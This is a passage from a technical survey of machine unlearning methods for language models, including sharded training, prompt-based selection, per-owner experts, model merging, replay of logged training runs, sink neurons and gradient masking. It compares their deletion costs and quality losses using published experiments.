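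Researchers tested S3T by fine-tuning Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, using four slices. Llama2-7B averaged about 61% on eight benchmarks with either S3T or ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama2-13B averaged between 63% and 64% with both. But the two models had already scored 58.7% and 61.4% before fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning added only about two points, these benchmarks could hardly have shown much loss in performance from using S3T.

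The Llama experiments also compared slice-by-slice training with ordinary training of one model, so they don't measure the downside of dividing the data among shards. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues timed deletions on image classifiers instead. Over 1,000 requests on CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and full retraining after every request took 25 times as long.

### Putting examples in the prompt

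Muresanu and colleagues replace fine-tuning with a method called ERASE, which chooses a few training examples and puts them in the prompt for the model to imitate. The model's weights don't change, so removing a record exactly only requires reproducing the choice of examples ERASE would have made without that record.

ERASE converts each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together, and groups the examples into clusters, one for each example the prompt can hold. It picks the example nearest the centre of each cluster. In one comparison, this worked better than random selection on most tasks.

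Even a record that never appeared in the prompt can shift a cluster's centre and so change which example is nearest to it. To keep this rare, ERASE uses the clustering method of Ginart and colleagues, which rounds every centre to a point on a randomly shifted grid. In a large dataset, one record seldom moves a centre enough to change its rounded position. The probability that it does is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, while the computation needed to cluster again is proportional to that size, so the expected computation per deletion doesn't grow with the dataset. It also doesn't depend on the size of the language model.

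Muresanu and colleagues tested this with LLaMA on 15 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks meant to be hard for language models. They compared LLaMA with ensembles of one, two and four fine-tuned models. With three or four examples in the prompt, LLaMA did about as well as the fine-tuned models on several tasks and much worse on others, and the researchers could not explain which tasks suited it.

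Longer prompts make every query more expensive. On a task about sports, deleting a record from one fine-tuned model took 71 trillion operations, while changing the prompt took almost none. But a query took 7.0 billion operations with the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. The prompt is therefore cheaper overall only if users send fewer than

71 trillion / (20.7 billion − 7.0 billion) ≈ 5,200

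queries between deletions. The table gives this break-even point for the four tasks that the paper costs in detail, chosen because prompting did as well as fine-tuning on them.

| Task | Four fine-tuned models | Two examples in the prompt | Four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports Understanding | 2,700 | 5,200 | 2,600 |
| WinoWhy | 1,400 | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 1,300 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
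| Timedial | 240 | 440 | 220 |

The Timedial figures follow from the paper's own costs; the published break-even points are ten times smaller, apparently by mistake.

A service that answers millions of queries between deletions would do better to retrain one fine-tuned model each time. But retraining took unusually little compute on these tasks, because fine-tuning needed only about 20 examples to reach its final score. A larger dataset would raise the break-even point, but two or four examples would also cover much less of its content.

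### Separate modules for separate data owners

*FlexOlmo*, from the Allen Institute for AI, partitions data by owner. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with seven billion parameters on one trillion tokens of public web text. They then added a module for each of seven other datasets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, which stood in for data that owners might not want to share.

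The combined model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An owner makes a new expert by copying the public one and training the copy on 50 billion tokens of private data. The public expert runs beside the copy during training, and only the copy and its router entry change, which keeps the new expert compatible with the rest. When owners trained without the frozen public expert, a smaller version of the combined model averaged 38.8 on a set of benchmarks, barely above the public model's 36.9.

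For a token with internal representation x, the router gives expert i the score rᵢ · x plus a constant, where rᵢ is a vector learned only from owner i's data. The finished model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token.

To leave an owner out, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its rᵢ. Nothing else in the model was exposed to the owner's data, so the result is identical to a model assembled without that owner, and no retraining is necessary. Removing a single document takes much more computation. The operator has to retrain the owner's expert on the remaining documents, up to 50 billion tokens, or delete the expert.

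This guarantee fails if the operator tunes the router after combining the experts, an optional step that Shi and colleagues use. The tuning uses only public text, but some of that text is picked by a classifier trained on the owners' data to find similar documents. The tuning also adjusts all the router's scores together while the experts are running, so each owner's expert affects the scores of the others. Deleting an expert later doesn't undo those adjustments.

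An operator can restore exact removal by going back to the untuned router or by repeating the tuning without the deleted owner's data. With all eight experts, going back lowers the average score only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

In the smaller version, with public text, mathematics, educational text and code, Shi and colleagues also trained a comparison model on all the data together. It averaged 51.5, about five points higher than FlexOlmo with an untuned router (46.7), but used about twice as much computation. When they trained the joint model with the same computation as FlexOlmo, and so on half as much data, it averaged 46.3, about the same as FlexOlmo.

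The experts memorise some of their data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents. FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert produced near-copies of 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on them.

### Subtracting a fine-tuned model

Separate models take a lot of storage when there are hundreds of partitions. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tune a copy of one pretrained model for each user and average the results into a single model. If w₀ is the list of pretrained weights and τᵢ is the change that comes from fine-tuning on user i's data, the merged model for T users is

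w = w₀ + (1/T) · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T).

The operator keeps the sum and discards the separate models. To delete user i, the program repeats that user's fine-tuning, subtracts τᵢ from the sum and divides by T − 1 instead of T.

The repeated run has to reproduce τᵢ exactly, which requires the same random seeds, software and hardware. The company must also still have the data it wants to delete, whereas a SISA operator never needs to process that data again. Kuo and colleagues point out both requirements. A smaller problem is that adding and then subtracting a number in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can leave a rounding error, so identical weights would require something like integer sums.

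Simply averaging users' models works badly when there are many users. On 200 invented authors from TOFU, the merged model was no more likely to give the right answers than the pretrained model. Other researchers had improved merged models with masks, which use one bit per weight to select the changes to apply for a particular user. But they calculated each mask by comparing the user's model with the merged one. A deletion changes the merged model, so the operator would have to fine-tune for every user again to rebuild the masks.

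Kuo and colleagues' solution, SIFT-Masks, chooses a random direction (up or down) for every weight before training starts. Fine-tuning can move a weight only in its assigned direction, and the mask marks the weights that moved. Each mask depends only on one user's data and the random directions, so the operator can delete it without changing the others. In one comparison on TOFU, the masks raised the probability of the right answer from 9% to 94%.

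In the largest experiment, a model with 700 million parameters predicted which of 20 forums a Reddit comment came from. The data came from 2,500 users. SIFT-Masks reached 82% accuracy, compared with 59% for plain merging, 74% for a single model fine-tuned on all users' data, and 86% for separate adapters for each user. SIFT-Masks needed 3 gigabytes of storage, while the separate adapters needed 95.

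The comparison with the single model is slightly unfair, because SIFT-Masks needs the identity of each comment's author to apply the right mask. After a user's data is deleted, that user gets the merged model without a mask, which is much less accurate.

Kuo and colleagues report that deletion takes up to 250 times less computation than retraining on the pooled data. This figure compares how many users' data the program must process again when 500 users leave one after another. One deletion took 20 training steps, while training the single model on the pooled data took at most 800, so each deletion took at most 40 times fewer steps than retraining.

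### Distilling an ensemble

An operator could also avoid running many models by distilling the ensemble into one student model. But distillation carries influence between shards, as it does in the method of S K and colleagues. If 20 teachers, each trained on its own shard, jointly label the student's training data, deleting data from any shard requires retraining the student from scratch.

In *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, Quan, Li and Montana (2025) restore the isolation with a method called PURGE. They train several students and give each one its own group of teachers, so a change to one teacher affects only one student. A student with c teachers receives its data in c chunks. Teacher 1 alone labels chunk 1, teachers 1 and 2 label chunk 2 together, and so on. If a deletion changes teacher 3, the labels for chunks 1 and 2 are still valid. The operator creates new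 labels for the later chunks and resumes training from the student's checkpoint at the end of chunk 2.

With N students and r slices per chunk, this is faster than retraining all the students by an average factor of

N · (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3).

With 32 teachers and 32 students, c is 1 and the factor is 32. If a single student learns from all 32 teachers, the factor drops to about 1.5, and it can't exceed 1.5 for any number of teachers or slices. An operator therefore has to run many students for each query to keep most of the reduction in deletion compute.

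Quan and colleagues tested PURGE only on image classifiers. With 32 teachers and 32 students, its accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 83.09%, compared with 83.44% for ordinary distillation, in which students learn from the whole ensemble. On CIFAR-100, a harder set, both methods reached only 26% to 27%, and the teachers only 30.5%.

### The shared pretrained model

All the language models in these experiments contain a pretrained model whose training data wasn't partitioned, so, as with SISA on a shared base model, the guarantee doesn't cover records that were also in the pretraining data. Such overlap could easily occur, since Kuo and colleagues used Reddit comments and Stack Overflow posts, which are common in the web text that companies use for pretraining.

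FlexOlmo covers the most data, since each owner's expert trains on tens of billions of tokens. Its guarantee doesn't cover the trillion tokens used to train the public model, including any copies of an owner's documents among them. An operator would have to pretrain each model from scratch on its own shard to cover all the training data.

### How much quality partitioned pretraining would lose

A scaling law gives a rough idea of the cost. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

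L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Dividing the data among 20 models multiplies the last term by 20^0.28, or about 2.3. The table applies the formula to models with seven billion parameters each, the size of FlexOlmo's public model, and one trillion training tokens in total. The last column gives the size of a single model that would reach the same loss if trained on all the data.

| Shards | Tokens per model | Predicted loss | Increase in perplexity | Equivalent single model |
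|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 2.05 | none | 7 billion parameters |
| 2 | 500 billion | 2.09 | 4% | 4 billion |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.15 | 11% | 1.9 billion |
| 20 | 50 billion | 2.29 | 27% | 0.6 billion |

With 20 shards, each model would be only about as good as a model trained on all the data with less than a tenth as many parameters. Its loss would be 0.24 higher than if it had trained on all the data itself. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the scaling law, and its constants give a penalty of 0.17. The penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 15 trillion tokens the original formula gives 0.11.

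These figures are for each model alone. Combining the models should recover some of the loss, as averaging logits did for Vyas and colleagues. The formula also assumes that a model sees each token once, so extra passes over a small shard might help. Sharing most of a network between data sources could reduce the penalty further, but known methods of sharing lack a full proof of removal.

The measured losses are mostly small.

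| Method | Model and data | Partitions | Quality compared with joint training | Cost of a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA with adapters | BERT-base, three text tasks | 5 shards | 1 to 5 points lower | About 146 seconds, against 1,580 to 1,868 |
| S3T | Llama2-7B and 13B, Alpaca | 4 slices | About the same | Switching off layers |
| ERASE | LLaMA, 15 BIG-bench tasks | None | Similar on several tasks, worse on others | Almost nothing, but dearer queries |
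| FlexOlmo, untuned router | 7-billion-parameter base, four datasets | 4 datasets | 4.8 points lower than with twice the computation | Nothing for a dataset, up to 50 billion tokens for a document |
| SIFT-Masks | FLAN-T5-Large, Reddit comments | 2,500 users | 8 points higher, with a mask for each user | 20 training steps |

These results don't contradict the scaling law, because every model in the table started from a shared pretrained model that had already learned the language. Its adapters or experts only had to learn a task or a subject. In the image experiments of Bourtoule and colleagues, too, partitioning reduced accuracy far less when models started from a pretrained network than when they were trained from scratch on ImageNet. The experiments on language models include no equivalent of the ImageNet test, which trained each model from scratch on a twentieth of the data.

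## Replaying a recorded training run without the deleted data

An operator who wants one ordinary model instead of an ensemble can record its training in enough detail to repeat the run later without the deleted data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) proposes a system for this and, in a 2026 revision, tests it on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

### What the system records

A GPU often can't hold a whole batch in memory, so training programs split the batch into microbatches, add up their gradients and then update the weights once. X's system writes a 32-byte log entry for every microbatch. The entry contains a fingerprint of the record IDs in their original order, the random seed, the learning rate, the current update number, the microbatch length, and a flag that marks the last microbatch before an update. A separate list maps each fingerprint back to the IDs. The log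 contains no training text.

The operator also saves regular checkpoints, as in SISA. These must include AdamW's running averages of past gradients, because earlier records influenced those too.

Checkpoints take up nearly all the storage. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a single checkpoint took 11.1 gigabytes, while the log and the ID list took 4.1 megabytes. The ID list needs protection because an ID can itself identify a person. X suggests replacing the IDs with pseudonyms generated from a secret key.

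### How the rerun leaves a record out

Suppose a company saved a checkpoint every 250 updates, and someone asks it to delete a record that first appeared in update 900. The company would remove the record's influence as follows.

1. Load the checkpoint from update 750, the last one that the record had not influenced.
2. Make a copy of the training data without the record.
3. Follow the log from update 750 onwards, with the original order, seeds and learning rates. Wherever the log lists the deleted record, insert a fixed dummy sequence and give its loss a weight of zero.
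4. If an update would consist only of placeholders, skip it. AdamW's momentum and weight decay would otherwise still change the weights.

X sums the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, so replacing a deleted record with a placeholder removes its contribution without increasing the weight of the other records in the batch.

The placeholder keeps the batch the same shape, which avoids a rounding problem. If the record were dropped instead, the batch would be smaller, and a GPU may add up the numbers in a smaller batch in a different order. The order can change the result because computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back down, whereas 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

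The rerun produces exactly the same model as a reference run that starts from the same checkpoint and blanks out the same positions, provided the software and hardware always turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Both runs begin with the same weights and optimiser state and receive the same numbers at every step, so they are still identical after the first step, and therefore after every later one.

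### Several models count as "trained without these records"

Engineers can train on the same retained records in many ways, and each can produce different weights. X compared three of these methods on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The first keeps the original schedule and replaces the deleted records with placeholders. The second keeps the schedule but leaves the deleted records out, so some batches are smaller. The third repacks the retained records into full batches.

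Repacking changes the run considerably. The original run used 20,256 records, 16 per update, for 1,266 updates. After 1,013 deletions, the remaining 19,243 records take 1,203 updates. Every record after the first deleted record can end up in a different batch, with a different learning rate.

The table shows how far the final weights of the second and third reruns are from those of the schedule-preserving reference, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences.

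| Deleted records | Share of updates rerun | Placeholders | Records dropped | Records repacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in the run | 100% | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 80% | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late in the run | 41% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

A distance of 3.2 across 162 million weights works out to a typical difference of about 0.00025 per weight. Dropping 20 records moved the model almost as far from its reference as dropping 1,013. In exact arithmetic, dropping a record and giving it zero weight should produce the same update, at least in a model without random dropout. The distances in that column therefore probably come from small rounding differences that grew over hundreds of updates. X didn't test whether any of the three models was better than the others.

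The schedule-preserving rerun supports only the claim that its weights are identical to those the original run would have produced with the deleted records blanked out. The text of those records can't affect the result, but their former presence still affects the schedule. The company planned 1,266 updates for 20,256 records, and a fresh run on the remaining 19,243 would be shorter. The rerun therefore exactly matches the blanked-out run, but its weights don't have the same distribution as weights from ordinary retraining.

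Repacking is closer to what most people would call retraining. It can also be exact, but the records can be repacked in many ways, so the operator has to say how the new schedule was chosen, which isn't necessary when keeping the original schedule. As with SISA run from saved seeds, the narrow claim holds even when people decide what to delete after seeing the model.

### Bit-for-bit tests

X ran the system on three models, each on a single GPU with fixed software versions and settings.

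| Model | GPU | Training data | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | RTX A6000 | 20,256 passages from Wikipedia, one pass | 20 early, 203 in the middle, 203 late, or 1,013 at random |
| Pythia 2.8B | A100 with 80 GB | The same number of passages, one pass | 1,013 at random |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RTX A6000 | 4,000 TOFU questions and answers, five passes | 400 |

For each model, X first replayed the run with nothing deleted and recovered the exact original weights and optimiser state. It then did a reference run on the full dataset with the deleted positions blanked out, and finally a replay on a copy of the data without the deleted records. In all six deletion tests, this replay matched the reference run bit for bit in both weights and optimiser state, including all 2,775,208,960 weights of Pythia 2.8B.

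The replay could not have used the deleted text, because the data it read no longer contained it. But the reference run and the replay share most of their code, so a bug in that code could affect both in the same way. A reference run with independently written code would be a stronger test.

The tests also cover only training that X added to finished models. Pythia's pretraining data includes English Wikipedia, the source of the passages, so the model had probably seen many of the "deleted" articles before the log began. The Llama model seems to have learned little from TOFU in the first place. It gave the correct answers to retained questions an average probability of 0.17, compared with 0.88 for a published model trained on the same questions. The experiment therefore can't show what replay does to strongly memorised facts, though this doesn't weaken the proof of exactness.

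### How much of the run has to be repeated

The position of the first deleted record determines how much of the run the operator has to repeat. If m deleted records are spread at random over one pass through the data, they divide the pass into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the first deleted record appears about 1/(m + 1) of the way in. For 400 deletions that is 1/401, or about 0.25%, so the operator has to repeat about 99.75% of the run.

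Training for several passes makes this worse, because every record already appears in the first pass. The table assumes the operator has a checkpoint from immediately before the first deleted record, but in practice the nearest earlier checkpoint is usually further back.

| Deleted records, at random | Share rerun, one pass | Share rerun, five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 96.7% |
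| 20 | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| 400 | 99.75% | 99.95% |

Replaying took almost as long as the original training run. Pythia 2.8B took 3,136 seconds to replay, compared with 3,183 originally, and Llama took 1,715 seconds, compared with 1,723. Both replays had to start from the beginning. The placeholders for deleted records also take as much computation as real records, so deleting 5% of the data doesn't shorten the run by 5%.

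For a single random deletion, replay reruns half of the training on average, compared with 5% for SISA with 20 shards. Batching requests saves more computation with replay than with SISA. Handling 400 requests one at a time would take the equivalent of about 200 full training runs, while handling them together takes slightly less than one.

Replay takes much less compute when the deleted records all appear late in training. In X's late-deletion test, the first of the 203 records came after update 750, so the replay covered only 41% of the updates. If a company saves all the records that people might withdraw until the last tenth of training, it will never have to rerun much more than that tenth to meet a request. But putting those records last may change what the model learns from them.

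X also proposes storing the bitwise difference between the model's states before and after each recent update. The operator could apply these differences in reverse to return the model to its exact state before it trained on a very recent record, without keeping a full checkpoint for every update. X doesn't report a large-scale test of this.

As in SISA, the operator then has to replace the checkpoints influenced by the deleted record with those saved during the rerun. X tested only one deletion request per run, so nobody has yet shown that the method handles a long series of requests smoothly.

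### From one GPU to a cluster

A large model trains on many GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and the cluster then adds the parts together. Changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and could repeat the run bit for bit. When they used four GPUs and changed nothing else, the training loss no longer matched.

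Even on an unchanged cluster, some operations add numbers in whatever order the processors finish. *DASH* (2026) traces one case of this to the backward pass of attention, the part of training that computes gradients for how tokens draw on each other. Engineers can force a fixed order, which the paper describes as increasingly standard practice in industry. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

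Making a run repeatable on the same setup adds fairly little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues list a figure of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a system for training large models. But a company might receive a deletion request years later, after it has replaced its GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues' own method, CertiSum, gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips and with different numbers of GPUs, though only over 200 training steps. On larger inputs, it took 12% to 60% longer than the same 4-bit training without the guarantee of identical results. On smaller inputs, it took up to 77% longer.

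In *OPEN-1B*, the longest test of reproducible training, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about 28 days. Anyone can replay any single step on one ordinary computer and check that the result is identical. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes the same feature for a more widely available training system.

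This reproducibility made training about five times slower than optimised PyTorch code. The extra computation would be enough for four ordinary retraining runs. A company that expects only a few batches of deletions would therefore do better to train normally and retrain from scratch when necessary.

Donaghy and colleagues did not test deletion, and their run has two complications that X's smaller tests avoid. They join documents into one long stream and cut it into fixed-length windows, and the model can read across document boundaries within a window. Giving a deleted document zero weight in the loss would still leave its text as context for the next document. The operator would have to overwrite its tokens with dummy ones, because cutting them out would shift every later window, which amounts to repacking.

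The second complication is that the training program reacts to the data. The program skipped five updates whenever the gradient became unusually large, which happened twice in the run. If a deleted document caused one of these skips, a rerun that copied the skip from the log would preserve a trace of the document. The rerun has to apply the rule again instead, which is impossible if there was no rule and an engineer decided to skip the updates after looking at a graph.

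Long runs can also change in ways that no log captures. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes training that lasts for weeks on rapidly changing software, during which hardware glitches can silently corrupt the computation. To replay such a run, the operator would need every software version and have to switch between them at the same training updates as in the original. A random glitch would not happen again, so the replay would differ from the original even if no data were deleted.

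### Runs without a log

If a company kept no log, it doesn't know which batch contained a given record, so it can't tell which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on that record. It also can't recover the batch order or the random seeds from the finished weights. Its only remaining option is to retrain from scratch with a new schedule.

Publishing everything about a run doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce its weights. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code, settings, checkpoints and logs of Olmo 3 7B. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained the model again with different software on Google's chips and judged the match by scores on held-out tests. Matching scores show that the recipe works, but a replay must produce identical weights.

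A company that didn't log a model's earlier training can still start a log when it begins fine-tuning, as X did with Pythia and Llama. It can then exactly remove the influence of training examples used in fine-tuning.

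## Close approximations to retraining without a full proof

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that for some learning methods, an operator with no log, checkpoints or access to the retained data cannot remove a record using only the finished model and the record itself. Training with these methods discards information that the removal would need.

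### When the model and the forget set aren't enough

Suppose a program takes labelled points on a line and returns the position of the leftmost positive point. One dataset has positive points at 3, 4 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the model "3". Deleting the point at 3 and retraining gives 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A removal procedure that receives only the model and the deleted point gets the same input both times, so it can't determine which answer is right.

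The theorem covers every learner for which some collection of datasets meets two conditions. First, the datasets all contain the forget set and produce the same model, or nearly the same distribution of models. Second, retraining on each dataset without the forget set gives results that are far apart from one another.

Guessing at random doesn't help much. The procedure can't give both 4 and 8 a probability above 50%, so for at least one of the datasets it misses the right answer at least half the time. If the reference misses it at most 1% of the time, an (ε, δ) certificate requires 0.5 ≤ e^ε × 0.01 + δ, so ε must be at least 3.9 when δ is negligible. If the reference never misses, no finite ε is enough. Radić and colleagues use Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, but the reasoning is the same.

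Like Koloskova and colleagues, they run the removal procedure on the retrained reference, but they require it to leave the reference nearly unchanged. This rules out a procedure that turns every model into zeros. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, deleting one record can move the retrained models any distance apart, so no fixed ε works for every dataset.

A learner can avoid the problem by storing more information about its data. Suppose the program trains on 1,000 points from a million possible positions on a line. For the random datasets that Radić and colleagues analyse, the ordinary model contains about 10 bits of information about the data. To support exact removal of up to 100 points, the model would need about 1,000 bits.

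Another of their examples uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression, on records that fall into categories. The positive and negative labels in each category cancel out, so every fitted coefficient is zero. Deleting one record makes a coefficient nonzero, by an amount that depends on how many records are in the deleted record's category. That number can't be determined from the zero coefficients.

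The theorem doesn't rule out removing data from language models using only the forget set. Large networks memorise a lot of their data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a removal procedure could use this memorisation. But common methods that need only the forget set, such as training the model to increase its loss on those records, will fail for some learners. An operator can prepare for deletions by controlling where in the network each record's influence goes, or can get the missing information from other models trained on the retained data.

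### Sink neurons for six million articles

FlexOlmo gives each data owner a separate module, which would be impractical for millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead let documents share neurons in different combinations. Their models, called NULLs, use an architecture from their earlier paper, *Memorization Sinks* (2025).

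NULLs change only the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In the main experiment, each of these layers has 500 shared neurons, which are active for all text, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. A random number generator seeded with an article's title picks 100 sinks for that article, so the same 100 are active every time the article comes up in training.

The method relies on how training distributes facts between the shared neurons and each article's sinks. When a fact appears in only one article, training on that article updates both groups to store it. Every other article also changes the shared neurons and tends to overwrite the fact there, while far fewer articles change the sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact sooner, and once the model predicts it well, the shared neurons receive only small updates toward storing it. Facts that recur across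 many articles still build up in the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. Training covered 32 billion tokens in seven passes. They blocked attention between different articles in the same training sequence.

At inference, the program picks the article most similar to the prompt and activates its sinks. To remove an article, the operator prevents the program from activating that article's sinks, and the program uses those of the next most similar article instead. This requires no further training or retained data.

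The researchers used GPT-5 to turn sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They divided the model's length-adjusted probability for the right answer by its average for plausible wrong ones, and treated a ratio above 1 as knowledge of the fact. They then compared the model with one retrained without the target articles.

For facts the retrained model got wrong, switching off an article's sinks sharply reduced the ratio, to about the retrained model's level. Facts survived if the retrained model could still work them out or if they appeared in several articles. When two methods fine-tuned a finished model to forget an article, they damaged knowledge from similar articles about as fast as knowledge from the target. On four general benchmarks, the NULLs model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model of the same size 55.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

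In a separate experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed the seven Harry Potter books from another one-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the books. They grouped the web text into 5,000 clusters by subject and treated the books as one more cluster. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted text from the books about as well as a model trained on the web text alone.

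In a relearning test, they fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. The model with its sinks turned off learned at about the same rate as a model never trained on the books. An ordinary model treated with NPO, a fine-tuning method that lowers the probability of unwanted text, recovered within ten steps. So the sinks seem to have held most of what this model learned from the books.

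### Why the evidence for NULLs is empirical

Every article updates the 500 shared neurons, the attention layers and the token embeddings. Ghosal and colleagues argue that training tends to leave isolated facts in the sinks, and their measurements support this, but nothing in the design limits what the shared weights learn from an article. The Wikipedia tests covered facts, so they could easily have missed an article's effect on a general skill or on the model's style.

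In experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, a smaller pool of sinks made articles share more of them, and the gap from retraining widened slightly. *Memorization Sinks* reports that the sinks also isolate a text less well if its repeated copies activate different sets of them. An article that appears under several titles would have this problem.

Requests that cover several articles could be harder. Suppose a request covers 40 articles that all mention the same private fact. The shared neurons learn facts that recur, so switching off the sinks of all 40 articles might leave the fact in the model, although a model retrained without those articles would not contain it. Ghosal and colleagues tested only requests that matched a source defined before training, and they call other requests an open problem.

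Switching off an article's sinks also leaves its information in the weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the title can reactivate the same neurons. For permanent removal, Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting those neurons' weights to zero, though their experiments only switched sinks on and off.

The trouble is that other articles use the same neurons. Six million articles with 100 sinks each make 600 million assignments in every layer. Spread over 8,000 neurons, that is

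6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles per neuron.

Two articles share 1.25 sink neurons on average, with about a 72% chance of sharing at least one. Permanently deleting one article would therefore remove neurons from about 4.3 million others. Most of these would lose only one or two of their 100, which would probably be tolerable, but the losses would accumulate with further deletions. Half of the pool would be zero after 55 random deletions, and 99% after about 370. At these settings, permanent deletion is practical for a handful of articles at most.

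### Gradient routing and masking

Operators who know in advance which topics they may need to remove can reserve part of the network for each one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by zeroing or scaling down the gradients outside a topic's reserved part when the model trains on text about that topic. After training, the operator deletes the reserved part.

In their main test, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, deleting the region removed more of the topic than retraining without the labelled stories, but it also made the model worse at other stories. Cloud and colleagues call the probable cause absorption. Once the region contains features for forests, the model also uses them to predict unlabelled forest stories, so the rest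 of the network has less to learn from those stories.

Absorption helps someone who wants to remove a topic, but it makes the result differ from retraining without the labelled records. The unlabelled stories belong to the retain set, so a retrained model would learn from them.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a method called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Biology articles updated only these weights. For 10% of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining 90% trained the whole model normally.

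After deleting the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology. It took 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens, to become as good at biology as an ordinary model. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles also took 350 steps, and one trained without only the biology articles took 325. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal activations on the unwanted topic, took only 50. Masking made training 5% to 6% less efficient.

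Even perfect labels would not have made this removal exact. Biology articles had shaped the reserved weights, which were active for most of the non-biology text. The reserved weights therefore affected the predictions on that text, which in turn affected the updates to the shared weights.

Switching the reserved weights off for all non-biology text would close this path. The shared weights would then match those from a rerun with the biology text blanked out, provided that nothing else, such as a limit on the size of their combined gradient, connected the two parts. But the reserved weights could no longer absorb unlabelled biology text, and that ability is the main reason for using the method instead of filtering the data.

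Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish to measure how much unlabelled text leaks into the shared weights. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but those models are far too small to show what would happen at production size.

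*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, GRAM, on models with up to five billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module to each MLP layer for every topic. Text on a topic always updates that topic's modules and sometimes updates the shared weights too. In a model with 800 million parameters, each batch of this text had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights, so the data to be removed directly changed the part of the model that stays.

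That model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. By switching its modules on and off, Roland and colleagues could roughly match five models trained on different selections of this data. After fine-tuning on 512 sequences from a removed topic, the GRAM model recovered about as little of that topic as a model trained on filtered data.

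With both GRAM and filtering, larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the removed topics. But Roland and colleagues note in a blog post that larger models are still better at those topics in absolute terms. As of July 2026, Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied GRAM to production models.

| Method | What data that may be removed updates | What other data updates | Largest model tested |
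|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Mainly the reserved region, in chosen layers | All weights | 0.7 billion parameters |
| Selective gradient masking | Only the reserved weights, if labelled | Shared weights, and usually the reserved ones too | 254 million |
| GRAM | Its module, and sometimes the shared weights | Shared weights, and sometimes a random module | 5 billion |
| NULLs | Shared weights and the source's own sinks | Shared weights and their own sinks | 1 billion |

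### Correcting a large model with two small ones

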